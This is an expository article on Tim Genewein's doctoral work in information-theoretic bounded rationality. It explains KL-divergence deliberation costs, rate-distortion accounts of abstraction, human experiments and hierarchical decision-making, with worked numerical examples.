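# Tim Genewein's doctoral work on bounded rationality and abstraction

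## Up to 2013: a decision-maker who pays for information processing

Tim Genewein, a machine-learning researcher who later worked at Google DeepMind, began his doctoral research in Tübingen in January 2012, in Daniel Braun's group at the Max Planck Institutes for Biological Cybernetics and for Intelligent Systems. He had written his master's thesis on robotic motor control at Graz University of Technology. On his profile page at the institute, he asked how an animal or a robot copes with conditions that keep changing. It has to adapt to the present conditions and also pick out what stays the same across all of them. Forming the concept of a chair, for example, means discarding colour, material and weight. Genewein hypothesised that limited processing produces abstraction, meaning that an agent responds in the same way to different situations. Researchers had usually taken nearly the opposite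 view, treating the discarding of details as extra work for the mind.

For the experimental part of the project, Genewein designed a virtual-reality task in which people had to correct for shifts between their hand movements and what they saw. The aim was to find out how the motor system chooses between models of a task. According to the German Research Foundation's (DFG) summary of Braun's project, Bayesian model selection, including its built-in preference for simple explanations, describes such choices.

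The theoretical part built on a framework by Pedro Ortega and Braun. They presented a first version in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) and derived the framework from axioms in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012), whose journal version appeared in the Proceedings of the Royal Society A in 2013. Genewein's fullest statement of his own results is *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making* (2015), which he wrote with Felix Leibfried, Jordi Grau-Moya and Braun. Grau-Moya also wrote a Tübingen dissertation on the theory, *Decision-Making under Bounded Rationality and Model Uncertainty* (2016).

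### When the best action is out of reach

In the standard theory of rational choice, a decision-maker faces a world-state w, such as a position on a chessboard, and picks an action a. A utility function U(w,a) measures how good that action is in that state. The rational agent picks the action with the highest utility or, if outcomes are uncertain, the highest expected utility.

Finding the best option can take too long. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) writes the rational choice as an algorithm: go through all the options, evaluate each, and keep the best so far. This works for ten options, but not for chess, where "play the best move" is a well-defined instruction that nobody can follow, or for an arm reaching for a cup, which has infinitely many paths to choose from. Ortega and Braun's own example is an antelope that has seen a predator and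 would be eaten before it had compared every escape route.

In the 1950s Herbert Simon proposed that real decision-makers satisfice instead of optimising, meaning that they search until they find an option that is good enough. Bounded rationality is decision-making under limits on information processing, and people still disagree about how to define it more precisely. Some take it to be optimisation that accounts for the time and effort of thinking. Others, mostly those who study simple heuristics, want to drop optimisation altogether, and they have a good argument. An agent that first had to calculate how much thinking was worthwhile would face a harder problem than the one it started with. Deciding how much to think about that calculation would be harder still, and so on without end.

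Ortega and Braun answer that the agent must not reason about its limits at all. It searches at random until its resources run out. To an observer, the probabilities of its choices then look like the solution to an optimisation problem. The equations below therefore describe an agent's choices, whatever internal process produces them.

### The price of changing a policy

The agent starts with a prior policy p₀(a), the probabilities with which it would choose its actions if it had no time to think. It looks at the world-state, deliberates, and ends with a posterior policy p(a|w). Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the deliberation has moved it:

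D(p‖p₀) = Σₐ p(a|w) log [p(a|w) / p₀(a)]

The divergence is zero if the agent's action probabilities don't change, and it grows as the agent shifts probability to actions it was unlikely to take before. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If a chess player starts with thirty equally likely moves and settles on one, the divergence is log 30, or 3.4 nats. It would be only 0.69 nats if the player's habits already gave that move a probability of one half.

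To explain why effort should follow this formula, Ortega and Braun begin with a physical example. A piston pushes a molecule in a box into a fraction p of the volume. This fixes an amount of information equal to −log p, and at constant temperature the work required is proportional to that amount. Setting a coin, a door or a train to a chosen state also fixes information, but the work required per unit of information is different.

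The argument rests on axioms, and the picture only motivates it. The first axiom is that narrowing a set of possibilities to a smaller one has a cost that depends only on the conditional probability of the smaller set. The others are that less probable results cost more, and that narrowing the set in two steps costs as much in total as doing it in one. The cost must then be −(1/β) times the logarithm of that probability, where β is a constant that sets the units.

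Ortega (2024), in *Why does every choice come with an entropy tax?*, explains the remaining step plainly. He treats deliberation as an event that changes the probabilities of the choices. He proves that its cost splits exactly into the average cost of bringing about the individual choices plus 1/β times the KL divergence from prior to posterior. He then replaces the individual costs with arbitrary numbers and flips the sign to get the utilities. This replacement is a modelling decision, which a sceptic can reject. A sceptic can also reject the axiom about two steps, discussed below.

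The agent now maximises its expected utility minus what the deliberation costs:

F(w) = Σₐ p(a|w) U(w,a) − (1/β) D(p‖p₀)

This is the free energy (in physics, the negative of a free energy difference). The inverse temperature β sets the exchange rate between information and utility. Each nat subtracts 1/β units of utility, so a high β means a small penalty for processing information. Genewein and colleagues reach the same expression by capping the divergence, with β as the Lagrange multiplier that enforces the cap.

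The best policy is

p(a|w) = p₀(a) exp(βU(w,a)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σₐ p₀(a) exp(βU(w,a))

Call this policy p*. The free energy of any policy p equals (1/β)[log Z(w) − D(p‖p*)]. The divergence D(p‖p*) is never negative and is zero only when p and p* are the same, so p* maximizes the free energy, and the maximum is (1/β) log Z(w).

As β goes to zero, the agent loses the capacity to deliberate and acts on its prior. As β goes to infinity, it always chooses the best action, as a classical maximiser does. In between, it chooses at random, with a bias towards better actions. Quantal response equilibrium, an earlier game-theoretic model of error-prone players, uses this rule with a uniform prior, while Ortega and Braun allow any prior. They also allow β to be negative for events that the agent does not control. The formula then gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and as β goes to minus infinity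 the agent plans for the worst case.

### Two actions, in numbers

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with utilities 1 and 0, and its prior gives each a probability of one half. At β = 1, the better action has weight 0.5 × e = 1.359 and the worse one 0.5, so Z is 1.859 and the agent picks the better action with probability 1.359/1.859 = 0.731. This policy has a KL divergence of 0.111 nats from the prior. The free energy is the expected utility minus the divergence divided by β, which gives 0.731 − 0.111 = 0.620. At β = 3, each nat subtracts only a third as much, so the agent moves further from the prior. The divergence rises to 0.502 nats, which subtracts about 0.17, and the agent picks the better action with probability 0.953. Its free energy is 0.785, compared with 0.5 if it had followed the prior.

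Genewein and colleagues describe rejection sampling as one way for an agent to act with a limited amount of information processing, such as half a nat. The agent draws an action from its prior and accepts it with probability exp(β(U(w,a) − T)), where T is an aspiration level at least as high as the best available utility. If the agent rejects the action, it draws again. The accepted actions follow the posterior policy exactly.

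With T set to 1 in the example, the agent always accepts the better action when it is drawn. It accepts the worse one with probability 0.37 at β = 1 and 0.05 at β = 3, and needs 1.46 and 1.91 draws on average, respectively. A higher β therefore makes the agent more selective but slower to decide. This procedure is a formal version of Simon's satisficing.

| β | Probability of better action | Divergence (nats) | Free energy | Average draws, T = 1 |
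|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.502 | 0.785 | 1.91 |
| infinite | 1 | 0.693 | 1 | 2 |

The average number of draws levels off at 2 because half of the draws produce the better action. This depends on T being equal to the best utility, which an agent may not know until it has finished searching. If the agent sets T to 2 to be safe, the averages become about 4 and 38 and keep growing exponentially with β, but the resulting policy is the same.

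However, choosing from a larger set of options is no harder if good options are just as common under the prior. Ortega and colleagues ran a similar procedure on a million options and point out that its performance depends on how common the good ones are.

Ortega and Braun's earlier link between β and sampling is looser than the one from rejection sampling, which gives the right policy at every positive β. Their agent draws numbered balls from an urn and keeps the highest number so far. In one example, with numbers from 1 to 10 and 0.02 deducted per draw, the agent does best to stop after about 35 draws. They prove that the distribution of the highest number approaches the exponential rule as β and the number of draws grow together. In that limit, both distributions put all their probability on the best option, so the theorem is little help with agents that can make only a few draws, which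 are the agents the theory is meant to describe.

### Bayes' rule as a special case

Updating a belief turns out to be the same operation as choosing an action. Let a stand for a hypothesis and w for some data, and let the utility be the log-likelihood, U(w,a) = log q(w|a), the logarithm of the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data. At β = 1 the exponential and the logarithm cancel, and the best policy becomes

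p(a|w) = p₀(a) q(w|a) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is now the overall probability of the data. This is Bayes' rule. The two-action example already contains an instance of it. Adding a constant to every utility leaves the policy as it was, so utilities of 1 and 0 can stand for any two hypotheses whose log-likelihoods differ by 1, which is to say that the data are 2.72 times as probable under one as under the other. Starting from even odds, a Bayesian would give the better hypothesis 0.731.

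Gottwald and Braun (2019) give another interpretation of β in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*. If the utility is the average log-likelihood per data point, β must equal the number of data points to recover Bayes' rule, so more data corresponds to more resources. Bayesian updating can still take a lot of computation, because Z can be very hard to compute and the KL term does not measure that work.

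### The other free energy

The neuroscientist Karl Friston also uses the term "free energy". His free energy principle holds that organisms keep themselves in their preferred states by minimising variational free energy. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, distinguish this quantity from the free energy used in models of bounded rationality. Variational free energy measures the mismatch between a trial distribution and a reference function. In ordinary statistics, the reference is a probabilistic model with the data filled in, and minimising the mismatch approximates Bayes' rule. Active inference, Friston's theory of action, also includes the agent's goals in the reference, as a probability distribution over the observations it wants.

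Ortega and Braun's agent has a utility function, separate from its beliefs, and a limit on processing. Without that limit, it always chooses the best action. In the best-known version of active inference, the agent favours actions whose outcomes match a desired distribution. If that distribution gives 70% to one outcome and 30% to another, an action that produces a 70–30 mix is a perfect match, whereas a utility maximiser would prefer to get the better outcome every time.

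The algebra of active inference is close enough to Ortega and Braun's to cause confusion. In *Decision, Inference, and Information*, Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025) write active inference as a KL-cost problem with the same exponential solution, but with a "precision" parameter in place of β and negative expected free energy in place of the utility U. Expected free energy favours actions that are informative about hidden states as well as those that lead to preferred outcomes. One could add a bonus for information to U, but Ortega and Braun's derivation does not require it.

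### Does KL divergence measure real effort?

The divergence indicates only loosely how many draws an agent needs. Genewein and colleagues prove that the average number of draws is at least the exponential of the divergence. For the two actions in the sampling example, this lower bound is 1.12 at β = 1 and 1.65 at β = 3. The agent with the well-placed aspiration level needs 1.46 and 1.91 draws on average, and the cautious agent needs 4 and 38, although both make the same change of policy at each β.

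They concede that the measure is only a lower bound for any implementation, and that differences in efficiency between implementations should show up in the price of information. This keeps the theory universal but makes it depend on a price that, as they also say, can be hard to determine in practice. Sometimes no single price is enough, as in the example, where the divergence can never exceed 0.693 nats while the number of draws the cautious agent makes grows without limit.

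In their 2019 paper, Gottwald and Braun ask which other costs would be admissible. They start from the smallest possible step of a decision, which, with a uniform prior, means moving a little probability from a less likely option to a more likely one. Any function that rises with every such step can serve as a cost, so there are many. KL divergence stands out because its total stays the same when a decision is split into stages, and they prove that every cost with this property is proportional to it. For a large family of other costs, deciding in one go costs at least as much as deciding in stages. They cautiously take this as a sign that KL divergence is the part of the cost that no better search method can remove. For example, finding an entry in a sorted list of 1,024 is slow if the entries are checked one by one, but takes ten steps if the list is halved each time. The KL divergence between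 considering all entries equally likely and knowing the right one is exactly ten bits.

Gottwald and Braun show that as β rises, the policies given by the exponential rule have higher values under every admissible cost function, so the choice of function does not change which agents are more limited. It does change the exact probabilities: in their example with three actions, the agent takes visibly different paths from its prior to the best action under KL divergence and under two alternatives. The exponential rule and the recovery of Bayes' rule are both specific to KL divergence.

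Gottwald and Braun pointed out in 2020 that any cost of this type depends only on where deliberation starts and ends, so an engineer cannot use it to decide how to trade time against memory or electricity. It also doesn't explain where the costs come from. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) repeats Christopher Sims's remark that this should bother a psychologist more than an economist. That seems fair, because a psychologist wants to know what the brain is doing, and an as-if description of its choices cannot settle that.

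It can still serve as a baseline, because for a given prior and utility function, the formula determines the highest expected utility that any agent can reach at a given divergence. One can then measure how far a real agent falls short. Gottwald and Braun compare this to Shannon's theory of coding, which sets limits on compression but doesn't supply the codes. The baseline depends on the prior policy, however, which Ortega and Braun take as given. In *Abstraction in decision-makers*, Genewein and Braun (2013) connected this framework with rate-distortion theory, Shannon's account of lossy compression, in which the agent gets the prior that best suits its whole range of situations.

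## 2013 to 2015: why limited processing leads to abstraction

In their 2013 paper, Genewein and Braun argue that an agent that lacks the resources to tell two situations apart has to respond to both in the same way, so it abstracts without a separate step. Artificial systems usually abstract in a separate step, in which they compare items and sort them into clusters to work with. This takes more computation than acting alone, so it should be hard for an agent short of resources. Genewein and Braun add that too few samples or a noisy signal, like a lack of computing power, can limit how much an agent finds out about its situation.

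They reached this result by asking which prior policy is best.

### The best prior policy

Suppose the agent meets world-state w with probability p(w) and starts from the same prior p₀(a) every time. For any set of posterior policies, the average divergence then splits into two parts:

Σ_w p(w) D(p(a|w)‖p₀) = I(W;A) + D(p(a)‖p₀)

Here p(a) = Σ_w p(w) p(a|w) is the marginal, meaning how often the agent chooses action a overall. I(W;A) is the mutual information between world-states and actions, or how much an observer could learn about the situation by watching what the agent does. It doesn't depend on the prior. The other part can't be negative, and it is zero when p₀ equals p(a). The best prior is therefore the agent's own average behaviour, and with that prior the agent's problem is to maximise

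Σ_{w,a} p(w) p(a|w) U(w,a) − (1/β) I(W;A)

Rate-distortion theory solves this same problem, apart from a change of sign. In Shannon's version, a sender transmits a message through a channel that cannot carry all of it, and a distortion function measures how much each possible error matters. In the decision version, the message is the world-state, the output is the action, and the distortion is negative utility.

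An action that the agent takes in only one world-state reveals that state and so adds to the mutual information, while an action taken with the same probability in every state adds nothing. An agent that must limit this information therefore favours actions that do reasonably well in many situations.

Two equations describe the solution:

p(a|w) = p(a) exp(βU(w,a)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σₐ p(a) exp(βU(w,a))

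p(a) = Σ_w p(w) p(a|w)

The first equation is the exponential rule from Ortega and Braun's theory, with the marginal p(a) as the prior. Each equation depends on the result of the other, so the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard tool of rate-distortion theory, solves them by iteration. It starts with a guess for p(a), computes the policies from the first equation, computes a new p(a) from the second, and repeats until nothing changes. The initial guess must give some probability to every action that might be useful, because an action whose probability starts at zero stays at zero.

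### Two tasks and an all-rounder

Genewein and Braun's first example has two equally likely tasks and four actions. Each task has a specialist action that is worth 1 in that task and 0 in the other. A general action is worth 0.7 in both, and the fourth action is worthless.

The two tasks mirror each other, so a round of the algorithm is easy to work out by hand. The algorithm multiplies each action's prior probability by the average of exp(βU) over the two tasks, then rescales the results to add up to one.

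| Action | Utility in task 1 | Utility in task 2 | Multiplier at β = 1 | Multiplier at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for task 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.86 | 10.54 |
| Specialist for task 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.86 | 10.54 |
| General | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.01 | 8.17 |
| Worthless | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At β = 3, the specialists have the largest multiplier. If all four actions start at a probability of 25%, the general action falls to about 0.3% after twenty rounds. At β = 1, the general action's probability relative to each specialist grows by about 8% per round, and eventually the agent always chooses it in both tasks.

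The switch between the two regimes has an exact location. Grau-Moya and Braun (2015), in *Adaptive information-theoretic bounded rational decision-making with parametric priors*, write the quantity to be maximised as (1/β) Σ_w p(w) log Z(w). If the agent relies on the two specialists, with a prior of one half each, this equals (1/β) ln((e^β + 1)/2). Each task is then the two-action problem of the earlier example, with the same free energies of 0.620 at β = 1 and 0.785 at β = 3. The general action yields 0.7 at any β, because using it everywhere requires no information. The agent switches where

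(1/β) ln((e^β + 1)/2) = 0.7

which gives a β of about 1.8, or a price 1/β of about 0.555. In Genewein and Braun's simulation the change comes at about 0.55.

The change is abrupt. Just above the switch, the agent picks the right specialist 86% of the time and processes about 0.41 bits per decision. Just below it, the agent processes nothing and gets 0.7. At the switch itself, the specialists and the general action have equal multipliers, so any mixture of them is equally good and the algorithm keeps the proportions it started with. This probably explains a spike in the simulation where the three useful actions briefly become equally likely, since a uniform first guess would have this effect.

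In this example the agent loses utility by abstracting, but it doesn't always have to. Genewein and Braun's second example uses patterns of coloured cells on a three-by-three grid:

- In task 1, each coloured cell is worth one point, provided that one row and one column stay white. Nine patterns reach the maximum of 4.
- In task 2, any pattern with exactly four coloured cells is worth 4. There are 126 of these, including the nine from task 1.
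- In task 3, a pattern with an even number of coloured cells is worth that number, so the best patterns have eight.

At β = 10 the agent treats the first two tasks alike, using only the nine patterns they share. It ignores the other 117 solutions to task 2 because using them would reveal which task it was in without earning more points. At β = 0.1 it treats all three tasks alike and accepts 4 points in the third instead of 8.

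### Groups that come from the utility function

In 2015, Genewein and colleagues built a larger example, in which a recommender system suggests another item to a customer based on which of thirteen items the customer has bought. The best companion item, such as a sleeve for a laptop, is worth 3. The best-seller of the item's category (computers, small appliances, fruit or baking) is worth 2.2, and the best-seller of its super-category (electronics or food) is worth 1.6.

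At β = 1.3 the system mostly suggests category best-sellers, so it treats a laptop, a monitor and a game pad alike. It makes specific suggestions for only three purchases: baking soda, baker's yeast and muffin cups. It does so because flour is a best companion for both yeast and muffin cups, so one specific suggestion gets the top score for two purchases. Pancake mix, the remaining baking product, scores 2.2 with the best-seller of either baking or fruit. If all thirteen purchases are equally likely, the equations assign the baking best-seller zero probability, and pancake mix is grouped with grapes, strawberries and limes.

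Genewein and colleagues group two purchases together if the same suggestion works well for both. They stress that the groups don't depend on any measure of similarity between the items, or on clustering them afterwards, so a group can include an item that doesn't resemble the others. A more recent framework, *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025), explores the related possibility that an agent's description of the world and its sense of what is desirable both emerge from its goal.

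When β is near zero, the system makes the same suggestion to everybody. If all purchases are equally likely, it suggests the best-selling food item, even to someone who has just bought a laptop, because seven of the thirteen items are food. As β rises, the system passes through a series of plateaus separated by sharp transitions. Along each plateau, it keeps the same set of suggestions but chooses among them less and less randomly. The set changes at each transition, as when the two electronics categories split into individual suggestions at a β of about 1.33. Most plateaus correspond to a recognisable level of abstraction.

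In the published plot, the maximised quantity dips in places as β rises. The true maximum can't fall, because a higher β reduces the penalty on every policy. The algorithm, which converges slowly near a transition, had probably not fully converged at those points.

The rate-utility curve plots the best achievable expected utility against the mutual information. For the two tasks above, it starts at a utility of 0.7 with no information, passes through 0.86 at 0.41 bits, and reaches 1 at one bit. As in the earlier theory, the curve serves as a baseline for real agents, but the modeller no longer has to supply the prior.

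The recommender example is limited, however, because Genewein and colleagues put the category best-sellers on the list of actions themselves and assigned their payoffs. The system finds which level of a ready-made hierarchy its limited processing can support, but it doesn't have to create a category such as "something for people who bake".

### What it costs to find the prior

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm evaluates every action in every world-state on each iteration, but the theory began with agents that can't do this even once. Genewein and Braun acknowledge that their framework leaves out the computation needed to find the best prior. This matters for their reversal of the older view, because the search for the prior may now do some of the work that clustering used to do.

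Grau-Moya and Braun offer a partial answer. Their agent meets one situation at a time, chooses an action by rejection sampling, and then makes that action slightly more probable in its prior. It never has to compute Z. In a simulation with five environments and ten actions, the agent needed fewer samples per decision as its prior approached the optimal one. Agents with a higher β took longer to approach the optimal prior.

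An agent could therefore acquire its abstractions as habits, with no separate grouping step. Its decisions would still be less efficient while its prior was poor, and the quantity it is supposed to maximise doesn't include that loss. The reversal seems right for an agent that has had time to adapt to a stable set of situations, but the theory doesn't determine which route to abstraction is more efficient for an agent in a new environment.

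### Earlier versions of the idea

Economists already had much of the mathematics. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) studied decision-makers whose actions can depend on their observations only through a channel of finite capacity. This became the theory of rational inattention, the name Genewein and Braun cite for the approach in economics. *Rational Inattention*, a review by Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), gives the same exponential choice rule, with a cost of information λ in place of 1/β.

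The review also describes the economic counterpart of abstraction, in which agents with limited processing usually consider only a few options even when the range is continuous. A shop that could charge any price, for example, may alternate between a regular price and a sale price. An exact test for which actions the agent will use is the average of exp(βU(w,a))/Z(w) over world-states, which equals 1 for an action in use and is no higher than 1 for the rest. In the two-task example, with a prior of one half on each specialist, the average for the general action rises above 1 as β falls below 1.8, which confirms where the switch occurs.

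Genewein and Braun also credit van Dijk and Polani with a very similar finding. In *Informational Constraints-Driven Organization in Goal-Directed Behavior* (2013), van Dijk and Polani applied a form of rate-distortion theory to agents that pursue goals over many steps, and found that "natural abstractions" and "ritualized behavior" emerged. Genewein and Braun's contribution was to connect rate-distortion theory with Ortega and Braun's cost of deliberation, and to interpret the result as an explanation of why agents abstract.

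### Tests on people

The most direct test was *Analyzing Abstraction and Hierarchical Decision-Making in Absolute Identification by Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Lindig-León, Gottwald and Braun, 2019), in which eleven people, one of them the lead author, judged the roundness of ellipses. Each trial began with a half-second video of moving dots, some of which traced one of twelve ellipses. The participant then pressed a button on a touch screen. A correct press earned 1 point on the twelve small buttons, which each stood for one ellipse; 0.8 on the six medium buttons, which covered two each; and 0.6 on the three large buttons, which covered four each.

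The experimenters varied the visual noise (easy, medium or hard) and the time allowed to respond (5 seconds or 450 milliseconds). Each participant completed 600 trials in each of the six conditions. A simple computer program could identify every ellipse, so any uncertainty came from the participants' processing.

As the task got harder, the mutual information between ellipses and responses fell, and people moved to the larger buttons, as the theory predicts. Lindig-León and colleagues then compared their performance with the rate-utility curve. Someone who processes no information can earn 0.2 points per trial by always pressing a large button. Participants achieved about 70% of the gain above this baseline that was possible with the information they used. But each additional bit brought them 0.22 points, compared with 0.21 for the optimal agent.

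All participants completed the conditions in the same order, from easy to hard. The experimenters chose this order because practice would have weakened the effect. Tiredness would have strengthened it, so they spread the seven hours over two days to keep participants from getting too tired.

A bigger problem is that ordinary expected-utility theory also predicts the move to larger buttons, since anyone who wants points and is unsure what they saw should press one. The detailed comparison of models is more informative, but its results are mixed. Models with a fixed prior were among the worst and failed to explain how people changed levels between conditions, which supports the idea that the prior adapts. But the basic model with an adaptive prior didn't fit best. It treats all misses alike, whereas people tended to err towards neighbouring ellipses. Two models in which a noisy percept feeds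 into Bayesian inference predicted individual responses best.

Lindig-León and colleagues reply that such noise is itself a limit on information, so these models also count as bounded rationality. This reply is consistent with the theory but makes it harder to refute. The 70% and the marginal rate are probably the more solid results, since they compare behaviour with an optimum and don't depend on how people reach their decisions. The experimenters also fixed the levels of abstraction in advance, like the categories in the recommender example, and they leave abstraction without preset levels for future work.

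*Occam's Razor in sensorimotor learning* (2014) reports Genewein and Braun's own experiment on a different claim, that people prefer the simpler of two models when both fit the data equally well. Participants drew a line through a cloud of noisy points that came from a hidden curve. The curve was generated by one of two models, a simple one that produced smooth curves or a more complex one that produced wiggly curves. During training, the experimenters told participants which model had generated the curve. In the test trials they didn't, and some of the clouds fitted both models equally well. For those clouds, people clearly preferred the simpler model, to a degree that matched Bayesian model comparison. Two control experiments showed that neither the lower physical effort nor a liking for smooth curves was enough to explain the preference.

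Genewein and Braun explain in *Bayesian Occam's Razor for structure selection in human motor learning* that this preference for simpler models comes from averaging over everything that a model could have produced. Suppose a simple model can generate ten different curves and a complex one a hundred, all equally likely. A curve that both can generate has a probability of 1/10 under the simple model and 1/100 under the complex one, so it favours the simple model by ten to one. A reasoner with unlimited resources would have the same preference. The experiment therefore supports the view that people compare models in a Bayesian way, but it does not show whether limited processing leads to abstraction. In *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the same kind of preference in preregistered experiments, where it persisted even when it hurt performance.

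### Is this what people mean by abstraction?

The theory covers one part of abstraction. In the chair example, it explains why discarding details saves effort and which details can be dropped. How objects are grouped depends on the payoffs. If the aim were to find firewood, wooden chairs would be grouped with wooden tables.

"Abstraction" can also mean finding a rule, which can call for a different response to every input. In *Structure learning and the Occam's razor principle*, Narain, Smeets and colleagues (2014) trained people on the relationship between two variables and then asked them to predict parts of it that they hadn't seen. The function that had generated the data best predicted their answers, and most of them could name it afterwards. They had abstracted a rule without learning to treat different inputs alike. The DFG summary of Braun's project suggests that this kind of learning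 might also come from the trade-off between utility and information. The 2013 and 2015 examples and the ellipse experiment don't test that suggestion, because in all of them abstraction means giving the same response to different situations.

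## 2015 to 2019: perception and hierarchies from the same trade-off

In the examples so far, the agent goes from world-state to action in one step. In the rest of their 2015 paper, Genewein and colleagues add a third variable, X, between them and give each step its own penalty for processing information. X can be a percept, which is all the agent knows about the world when it acts. It can also be a choice of model, meaning a set of habits that suits some situations better than others.

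### Perception that serves the decision

In the serial case, the agent forms a percept x of the world-state w and then chooses its action from x alone. It maximises

E[U(w,a)] − (1/β₁) I(W;X) − (1/β₂) I(X;A)

where E[U(w,a)] is the expected utility, 1/β₁ is the price of information in perception, and 1/β₂ is its price in choosing an action. Engineers usually start with a given sensor, described by the probabilities p(x|w), and work out how to respond to its signals. Here the agent optimises the sensor too. The solution is

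p(a|x) = p(a) exp(β₂ Σ_w p(w|x) U(w,a)) / Z(x)

p(x|w) = p(x) exp(β₁ ΔF(w,x)) / Z(w)

ΔF(w,x) = Σₐ p(a|x) U(w,a) − (1/β₂) D(p(a|x)‖p(a))

Here p(x) and p(a) are the overall frequencies of percepts and actions, and the two Z terms make the probabilities add up to one. The rule for actions is the same exponential rule as before, except that utility is averaged over the world-states that could have produced the percept. The weights in this average, p(w|x), come from Bayes' rule. Genewein and colleagues derived the agent's use of Bayesian inference from the optimisation rather than assuming it.

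Perception follows the exponential rule too, with ΔF in place of utility. ΔF(w,x) is the free energy of the action step in state w after percept x, so a percept is good if it leads to good decisions that don't take much deliberation. The formula has no separate term for how accurately a percept copies the world. If two world-states have the same utility for every action, ΔF is the same for both, and the agent perceives them the same way, no matter how little processing perception takes.

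### An animal that hunts and flees

Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with an animal that meets nine others of three sizes. The three large ones are predators, and the only sensible response is to flee. The three small ones hear badly, so it is best to sneak up on them. Each has a specific sneak-up pattern that works better than the general one, but using the wrong pattern lowers the chance of success. The three medium-sized ones hear well, so an ambush works better than sneaking up. Each also has its own kind of ambush, but it works no better than the general one.

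The table shows what the agent tells apart at three settings of the trade-off parameters. The last column gives the information needed to make these distinctions if all nine animals are equally common and the agent makes no mistakes.

| β₁ (perception) | β₂ (action) | What the agent tells apart | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | Each small animal, medium-sized animals, large animals | 2.11 |
| 8 | 1 | Prey and predators | 0.92 |
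| 1 | 10 | Prey and predators | 0.92 |

At the first setting, the penalty for processing information is small in both steps, but the agent still doesn't tell the medium-sized animals from each other, or the large ones. Recognising all nine animals would take 3.17 bits, and the extra information would not improve any decision. Genewein and colleagues compared this agent with one with a conventional sensor, which reports the animal's size with some noise. Both process about 2 bits in perception. The conventional sensor spreads them evenly across all sizes, so it sometimes confuses one small animal with another. The agent then picks the wrong sneak-up pattern and gets less utility.

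When β₂ falls to 1, the agent can no longer process enough information to hunt small and medium-sized prey in different ways. The limits on perception haven't changed, but the agent stops telling these two groups apart because it would treat them alike anyway. An agent with the conventional sensor, which doesn't adjust, achieves the same utility, about 3, but processes more information to do so.

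With β₁ at 1 and β₂ back at 10, the agent could handle a varied set of actions, but it can't see well enough to use them. It uses the little information it has to recognise predators, and again earns about 3. A conventional sensor with the same amount of information is so noisy that an agent using it earns less.

The agent therefore forms the same two concepts, predator and prey, whether the limit is on its senses or on its choice of actions. It would be hard to tell from its behaviour alone which one was limited.

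### Choosing a specialist

In the parallel case, the agent can look at the world-state twice. It first uses w to choose a model x, which comes with its own prior policy p(a|x). It then deliberates from that prior, using w again. The quantity to be maximised is

E[U(w,a)] − (1/β₁) I(W;X) − (1/β₃) I(W;A|X)

where I(W;A|X) is the information about the world-state that the agent adds after it has chosen the model. The action follows the exponential rule with the model's prior:

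p(a|w,x) = p(a|x) exp(β₃U(w,a)) / Z(w,x)

The earlier result about the best prior applies to each model separately, so the best prior for a model is the average behaviour in the situations where the agent selects that model. The choice of model works like perception in the serial case, with the free energy of the later step as its utility, so a good model leaves little to work out in that step.

The example is a medical service in which an automated system examines each patient and refers them to one of three specialists, who can take further measurements. Patients may have heart disease, lung disease A or lung disease B, each of which has two types. Each type has a specific treatment, and each disease has a general treatment that works slightly less well. The general treatment for heart disease is the least effective of the three. A still more general treatment works for either lung disease.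 The service lacks the resources to identify all six types.

If all types are equally common, the best arrangement has one specialist for each disease. The heart specialist takes measurements to find out which type the patient has, while the two lung specialists take no measurements and always give the general treatment for their disease. If heart disease is more common, the best arrangement has one specialist for each type of heart disease and one for all lung diseases. Each heart specialist can then treat all their patients the same way, and the lung specialist measures just enough to tell A from B.

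Patients get the same treatments under both arrangements, so the total information is the same, but it is divided differently between the automated system and the specialists. With one heart specialist, each heart patient requires one bit of processing by a specialist. With two heart specialists, each lung patient requires that bit instead, if A and B are equally common. When the automated system uses fewer resources per bit than the specialists, it should do as much of the sorting as possible, so a second heart specialist is worthwhile once heart patients outnumber lung patients.

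### 2.6 bits from elements that can carry 1.58

Dividing the work this way also lets small components together handle a task too large for any one of them. To give each of six equally common disease types its specific treatment, the service has to process log₂ 6 bits, or about 2.6. Genewein and colleagues suppose that a manufacturer can make elements that process information at two-thirds of the usual price but can handle at most log₂ 3 bits each, or about 1.58.

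A single element is too small. Connecting two in series doesn't help, because an action that depends only on the percept can't carry more information about the world than the percept does, so the limit is still 1.58 bits. In the parallel case, the automated system can use 1.58 bits to sort the six types into three pairs, and the specialist can then use one more bit to decide between the two types in a pair, for a total of about 2.6 bits.

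It makes sense to use both stages only under two conditions:

- β₁ must be larger than β₃, so that choosing a model is cheaper than the specialist's deliberation. Otherwise the specialists should do all the work.
- X must have few possible values. With six models for six disease types, the automated system could do everything, and the specialists would have nothing left to decide.

In the example, β₁ is 15 and β₃ is 14.999, which is just enough of a difference to meet the first condition.

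The gain over a one-step system comes entirely from the elements with a smaller deduction of utility per bit. At the usual rate, the deduction for 2.6 bits is about 0.26 units of utility, compared with 0.17 at the reduced rate. If the rate were the same everywhere, dividing the work could never save utility, because I(W;X) + I(W;A|X) is always at least as large as I(W;A). The theory therefore explains how to divide work among components that are too small to do it alone, but it gives no reason to prefer a hierarchy to one large component with the same rate. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether there are other reasons, but they suggest that a hierarchy might need fewer changes when the environment changes, since its more abstract levels could stay much the same.

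### One objective for both cases

The serial and parallel cases are both special cases of a general problem, which is to maximise

E[U(w,a)] − (1/β₁) I(W;X) − (1/β₂) I(X;A) − (1/β₃) I(W;A|X)

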